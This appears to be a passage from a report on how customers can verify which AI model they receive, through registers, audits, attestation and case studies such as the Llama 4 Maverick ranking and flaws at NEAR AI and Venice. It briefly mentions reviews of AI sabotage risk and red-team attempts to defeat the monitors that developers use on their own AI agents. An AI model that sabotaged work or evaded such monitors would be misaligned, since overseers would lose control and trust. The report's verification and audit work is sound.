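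Secrecy is a stronger objection to registers that ask about training data or architecture than to those that ask only for a hash, which reveals neither. But a thief could use a closed model's published hash to prove to a buyer that stolen weights are genuine. A commitment that includes a secret random number avoids this. Competitors could still infer from the date of an entry that a release is coming, so developers should be free to register a model on the day they launch it.

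The most serious objection is that a register can turn into a licensing system. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues would enforce registration mainly by requiring other companies to use only registered models. Whoever runs the register could then keep a model off the market by refusing or delaying its entry, much as Chinese regulators can. This would be hardest on hobbyists and small teams, who publish a large share of open models. A register meant only to identify models can avoid the problem by accepting every correctly signed entry, including those signed under a pseudonym, and leaving safety judgements to others.

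Critics also worry that entries will go out of date because models change so often. This is a problem for a register of services, but less so for a register of weights, because new weights get a new entry and the old entry remains correct. The link between a name and an entry can still go out of date, so a name like OpenAI's chat-latest would need its own dated record of which entry it points to.

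A national register would also be too narrow, because American hosts serve Chinese models. But a signed hash is the same in every country, so several registers could copy one another's entries without first agreeing on a shared law.

### A minimal useful entry

Suppose a fictional developer, Northlake, releases an open-weight model named Heron 2 and a closed one named Heron 2 Max. Six fields would be enough:

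| Field | Heron 2 | Heron 2 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Northlake | Northlake |
| Version name | Heron 2, release 1 | Heron 2 Max, release 1 |
| Identifier | Hash of the manifest | Commitment to the secret weights |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Signer | releases@northlake.example | releases@northlake.example |
| Withdrawal | None so far | None so far |

Suppose Heron 2 consists of the three tiny files from the earlier manifest example, whose toy hashes are 792, 660 and 503. Applying the toy hash to that list gives 792 × 31 + 660 = 25,212, which leaves 212, and then 212 × 31 + 503 = 7,075, which leaves 075. The register needs to store only 075. In the tampered copy, the second file's hash is 691, so the same calculation gives 036.

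When Northlake withdraws a model, it should keep the entry and add a signed notice with the date, the reason and any replacement, because people still running the model need to find the warning. Software could check for such notices before loading a model.

Each of the earlier checks needs a reference value, and the entry would supply it or help users find it:

| Check | What the entry contributes |
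|---|---|
| Hashing a download | The expected hash and signer, from a source other than the download page |
| Repeating a conversion | The hash of the original files |
| Testing a hosted model's replies | The exact release that the trusted copy should match |
| Hardware attestation | The files from which anyone can calculate the attested root hash |
| Cryptographic proof | The commitment that belongs to the model's name |
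| Reading a model card | A hash that the card's test results can refer to |

To attest a closed model, Northlake would also have to add the root hash of the weights to the entry. Each precision would need its own entry.

The entry doesn't cover safeguards or system prompts. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would have the same identifier if Anthropic used the same random number for both commitments, even though they respond differently to some requests. A register shows what a host should be running, not what it is running, so it is useful only alongside one of the other checks.

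### What stops a false entry

A stranger who lists a malicious model as Heron 2 can't produce Northlake's signature. But the stranger could register a similar name and sign with an address at a similar domain, much as the makers of the fake Privacy Filter used a lookalike account name. The register should therefore show the signer's domain prominently, and somebody should check any new publisher whose name resembles an existing one.

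If Northlake went bankrupt and its domain expired, a stranger could buy the domain and sign new releases in Northlake's name, just as strangers can take over abandoned accounts on Hugging Face. A register can prevent this by never reassigning a developer's name and by requiring developers to sign any new key with their old one. If a developer has lost the old key, a person has to review the change.

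The register's operator could also cheat. It can't forge Northlake's signature if users learned Northlake's identity somewhere else, but it could introduce a false signer to new users, or hide a withdrawal by showing people an old copy of the register. A transparency log lets Northlake discover the false signer if it checks the log. To make withdrawals harder to hide, the rules could require the operator to sign a new statement of the register's contents every day, and users' software could reject any copy more than a day old.

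Northlake itself could still register a small model's weights as Heron 2 Max, and every attestation and proof that refers to the entry would pass. If the weights were open, anyone could download the model and check whether it performed as advertised. If the weights are closed, outsiders can test the replies, but only someone with access to Northlake's systems can confirm that the registered weights are the ones it trained and evaluated under that name.

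## Commissioning a third-party audit

A developer that won't publish its model's weights may still let an auditor examine them, along with its training records and test logs, under a confidentiality agreement. The findings help only customers who are using the model the auditor examined.

### The steps of an audit

Suppose Northlake hires an auditor shortly before it launches Heron 2 Max. A complete audit would go like this:

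1. Northlake and the auditor fix the claim. No test could refute "Heron 2 Max is safe", but "with its safeguards on, release 1 answers fewer than 1% of these 2,000 harmful requests" could turn out to be false.
2. The auditor identifies the version by recording a commitment to the weights, together with the precision, system prompt, safeguards and sampling settings.
3. Northlake gives the auditor access. An API is enough for counting refusals, but to find out how Northlake trained the model, the auditor needs its records and staff.
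4. The auditor runs the tests on a copy that matches the commitment.
5. The auditor publishes the result next to the commitment and states what Northlake made it leave out.
6. After the launch, and at intervals from then on, the auditor confirms that customers' requests reach the version it tested.

Some claims cover more than one model, so a single identifier isn't enough to check them. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, covers Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic extended the claim to future models within a specified scope. A hash can't show whether a later model falls within that scope, so someone has to judge each one.

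The sixth step, checking that customers receive the model that was audited, is usually missing. *Trust from afar* points out that audits and safety evaluations assume that the model a provider claims to serve is the one answering users. METR's *Updates* lists its work for 2026, which includes evaluations of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release, reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and attempts to defeat the systems with which Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their own AI agents. None of the entries is a check on which version customers later received. Testing before release lets the developer fix what the auditor finds, but the auditor finishes before there is any service to check, and the developer may then keep training the model or change its safeguards.

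An auditor could do a rough version of the sixth step quite cheaply, even for a closed model. While it has access, the auditor can collect reference replies from the genuine model, then compare them after the launch with the replies ordinary customer accounts receive. It should collect them on a machine whose logs the developer can't read, or the developer could recognise the prompts later. This check would probably miss an 8-bit copy of the model, but it should catch a different model.

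### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and announced that the model had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. That score put it in second place. But the score came from Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. Meta mentioned this version and its tuning in the small print of the announcement.

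People who downloaded Maverick soon noticed that it wrote differently from the model on LMArena, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The released version came 32nd when LMArena added it to the ranking.

A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that also performed well on LMArena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He attributed users' reports of uneven quality to hosts' set-ups, which he expected to take several days to get right. LMArena updated its policies and said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was customised.

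The LMArena ranking misled people because they applied one version's score to another version with nearly the same name. Meta was entitled to test any version it liked, the tested version's full name included the word "experimental", and LMArena's votes were genuine. People found out within days because they could download Maverick and compare. With a closed model, they would have had only the developer's API, and showing that the ranked version was a different one would have been much harder.

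### Tying a test result to the weights

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose running an audit's tests inside a TEE. This suits a developer and an auditor who don't trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't prepare the model for them. The procedure has five steps:

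1. The TEE starts from public software and creates a key pair. Both sides check its attestation before sending it anything.
2. The developer uploads the encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and questions.
3. The TEE hashes all of them, runs the tests and produces one overall result.
4. It signs a statement that ties the result to the hashes, and publishes the statement in a transparency log.
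5. When the developer later serves the model, another TEE hashes the weights and refuses to continue if they don't match the statement. Each reply comes with an attestation linking the model, the test result, the prompt and the reply.

The fifth step checks that the model being served is the one that was audited, which ordinary audits do not do. If Meta had earned a benchmark score this way with the experimental Maverick and then tried to serve the released version under the same statement, the hashes would have differed and the server would have stopped.

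Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's TEEs, which had no GPU. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they had to store at 4 bits to fit it into memory. For comparison, they ran the same 4-bit model on ordinary processors and a 16-bit version on a GPU:

| | TEE | Ordinary processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | \$5.80 | \$2.61 | \$0.12 |
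| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By these figures, the TEE cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper reports an overhead of 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU. Most of the extra cost comes from doing without a GPU, and the TEE itself adds a factor of only about 2.2. Processing 100,000 tokens takes about 15 hours on the prototype, compared with 8 minutes on the GPU.

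Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version using GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times. That may be pessimistic, since Cai and colleagues measured a loss of 3 to 15% when they ran a model of similar size on a protected H100. Even at the prototype's prices, a benchmark of 100,000 tokens costs less than a lunch. Speed is the bigger obstacle, especially for tests where a model works on a task for hours.

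The scheme's use of a 4-bit copy is a weak point. A trusted execution environment (TEE) can attest that it made the copy from the full weights, so that the developer can serve the full model and cite the copy's score. But the attestation shows only where the copy came from, not that it performs as the full model does. In the prototype's results, the two differed by 7.5 percentage points on MMLU, though the 4-bit model's shorter context may explain part of the gap. An auditor should report such a score as the 4-bit copy's, not the full model's.

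The parties also have to trust the chip or cloud company behind the TEE, in this case Amazon. They could repeat the audit on several companies' hardware and let each customer decide whose attestation to believe, but a flaw in any one of those systems could then leak the weights or the questions. The scheme also works only for tests that can be written as programs, which leaves out much of what a skilled human investigator does.

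### Who carries out audits

Government institutes also test models, often before release and by agreement with the developer. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When the US center evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it knew which weights it was testing. Its results may not apply to the version a particular host runs.

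Commercial certifiers mostly examine companies. A common certificate for AI companies, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, including who is responsible for what and how it assesses risks. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025 from the audit firm Schellman. The certificate may be good evidence of orderly management, but it doesn't depend on which weights the company serves.

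The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, works on standards for auditing AI developers. In January 2026 it proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They range from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous verification that would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the lowest level as a baseline for frontier model developers and the next level as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

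These levels matter for identity because a dishonest developer can show an auditor the model it claims to serve and then serve another. Only the upper levels are meant to deal with that. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the review. It has also said in the past that it did not intend to claim to have audited anything. Both statements affect how much assurance readers can take from "METR reviewed this" on a model's system card.

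There is also a dispute about how much auditing some paid certificates involve. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, a start-up that uses AI to help companies obtain security certificates, of supplying reports with conclusions written before an auditor had examined the evidence. Delve called the post misleading and said that it only automates the preparation, that independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that it gives customers templates rather than ready-made evidence. LiteLLM, a Delve customer whose software passes requests to many AI models, announced that month that it would renew its certificates through another company.

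An anonymous accusation doesn't prove that the certificates were worthless. But even if Delve's reply is entirely accurate, customers have a problem, because they know which company sold the certificate and may never have heard of the audit firm responsible for it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much access a developer can allow. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's use of AI in its own research was speeding up progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 27 weeks of one person's work. The staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use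 of AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on what was missing. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

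Telling readers how much has been redacted is much better than redacting silently, but they still can't repeat the analysis. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In a review published in May (METR, 2026), it found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of the sample size and framing of a survey on AI use. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access three months later, including to a private version of its August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

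An evaluator with this much access could also record a cryptographic commitment to the weights of each model it examined. The commitment wouldn't help a competitor, but a right to redact "any non-public information" would cover it, so the contract should exempt it before the work begins.

Developers have good reason to limit access, since every outsider with sensitive information is another target for thieves. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys and later probed its public systems. The key worked only for public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

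### Six companies have to hire an auditor by New Year's Eve

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company is supposed to have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no new legal requirements, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

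On 3 December the White House announced dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out. The commitments settle very little about the audits themselves:

| Question | What the companies have agreed to |
|---|---|
| Who hires the auditor? | Each company, by 31 December 2026 |
| What makes the auditor independent? | The accord uses the word, but the reported terms don't define it |
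| What standard does the auditor apply? | Each company is to have minimum internal standards for its controls by 31 January 2027 |
| Who sees the findings? | A committee of the company's own board |
| When must the audit be finished? | No date |

Oddly, the companies must choose their auditors a month before their own standards must be in place. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January, an even weaker commitment.

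The reported terms do not require the auditor's findings to be published. A customer may therefore learn that OpenAI has an auditor without learning what the auditor found, or which version of which model the findings cover. The auditors will assess whether safety controls work, but the reported terms do not require them to check that customers receive the version those controls apply to. One extra clause in each contract would add this requirement, and the companies have not yet had to sign those contracts.

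### What volunteers found and missed

Private inference services, which run models in TEEs, publish much of their software, so anyone can audit it. Miller reports that the only professional audit of this software was a 2025 review by the security company zkSecurity of dstack, a program that NEAR AI, Phala and their reseller Venice all depend on. Volunteers have done most of the other auditing, and Miller knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in this software.

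The company teemoon makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service and has published a review of every software image NEAR AI has released since July 2026, dozens in all. In August its reviewers noted that some control routes in SGLang, the program that runs the models, required no password. In September they noted that only NEAR AI's proxy stood between those routes and outside requests.

The intruder who attacked NEAR AI in November used one of these routes. It was meant for updating a model's weights, but it could execute the data it received as code, and a flaw in the proxy let an outside request reach it. teemoon's reviewers had found that the route was unprotected but had missed both of these problems. A reviewer concerned with the model's identity should have paid particular attention to the route, because its purpose was to change the model while the server was running.

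The flaw in Venice's service was also in code that anyone could read. A customer's app sends a key that the server uses to encrypt its answer. This key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrites it every time. An insider at Venice, or somebody who broke into its servers, could put in a different key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported this in November. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March had missed it, including one by Miller and two by the developer Juraj Bednar.

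All four reviews missed the flaw. If each had an independent 50% chance of finding it, that would happen only about 6% of the time. Either the flaw was harder to find than this assumes or, perhaps more likely, the reviewers all looked for the same kinds of problem. The four reviews therefore gave much less assurance than a customer might expect. A customer who commissions a second audit should probably choose people with a different background and give them a different starting point.

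### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays

Of the five tests for an intermediary, independence separates these auditors most clearly:

| Auditor | Who chooses it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the US accord | The company it audits | Presumably the same company |
| Commercial certifier | The company it certifies | The same company |
| METR | The company, by granting access | Donors |
| Government institute | The government, though closed models usually require the developer's cooperation | Taxpayers |
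| Volunteer | The volunteer | Usually nobody |

The US accord comes closest to the old rules for factory audits in Gujarat. It is weaker in one respect, because Gujarat's auditors measured against legal limits and could lose their licences.

METR has partly solved this problem by relying on donations instead of developers' fees. It raised commitments of around \$71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free access and tokens from the companies it evaluates, but a bigger limitation is that it needs their consent for inside access. Anthropic's decision to invite METR back after the critical review in May is encouraging. But a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to invite anyone, and the public won't learn what a review would have found.

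How much an auditor can check depends on its access. METR and the government institutes can examine closed models that volunteers can't. Volunteers can still read the software of a private inference service without asking permission. A commercial certifier may be able to test a model's identity, but its usual certificate doesn't require it.

METR and teemoon put their names on specific, dated findings. An auditor that reports only to a company's board makes no public claim, so customers can't hold it responsible for a mistake. It could still lose clients if a scandal came out, but those clients would be other AI companies.

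Volunteers have little money at stake, but some have openly admitted their mistakes. After the attack on NEAR AI, teemoon published a page stating that its audits had "recorded the open door" and missed both steps of the attack. Miller said his own review was one of the four that had missed the flaw at Venice. The reported terms of the US accord would not require paid auditors to admit such mistakes.
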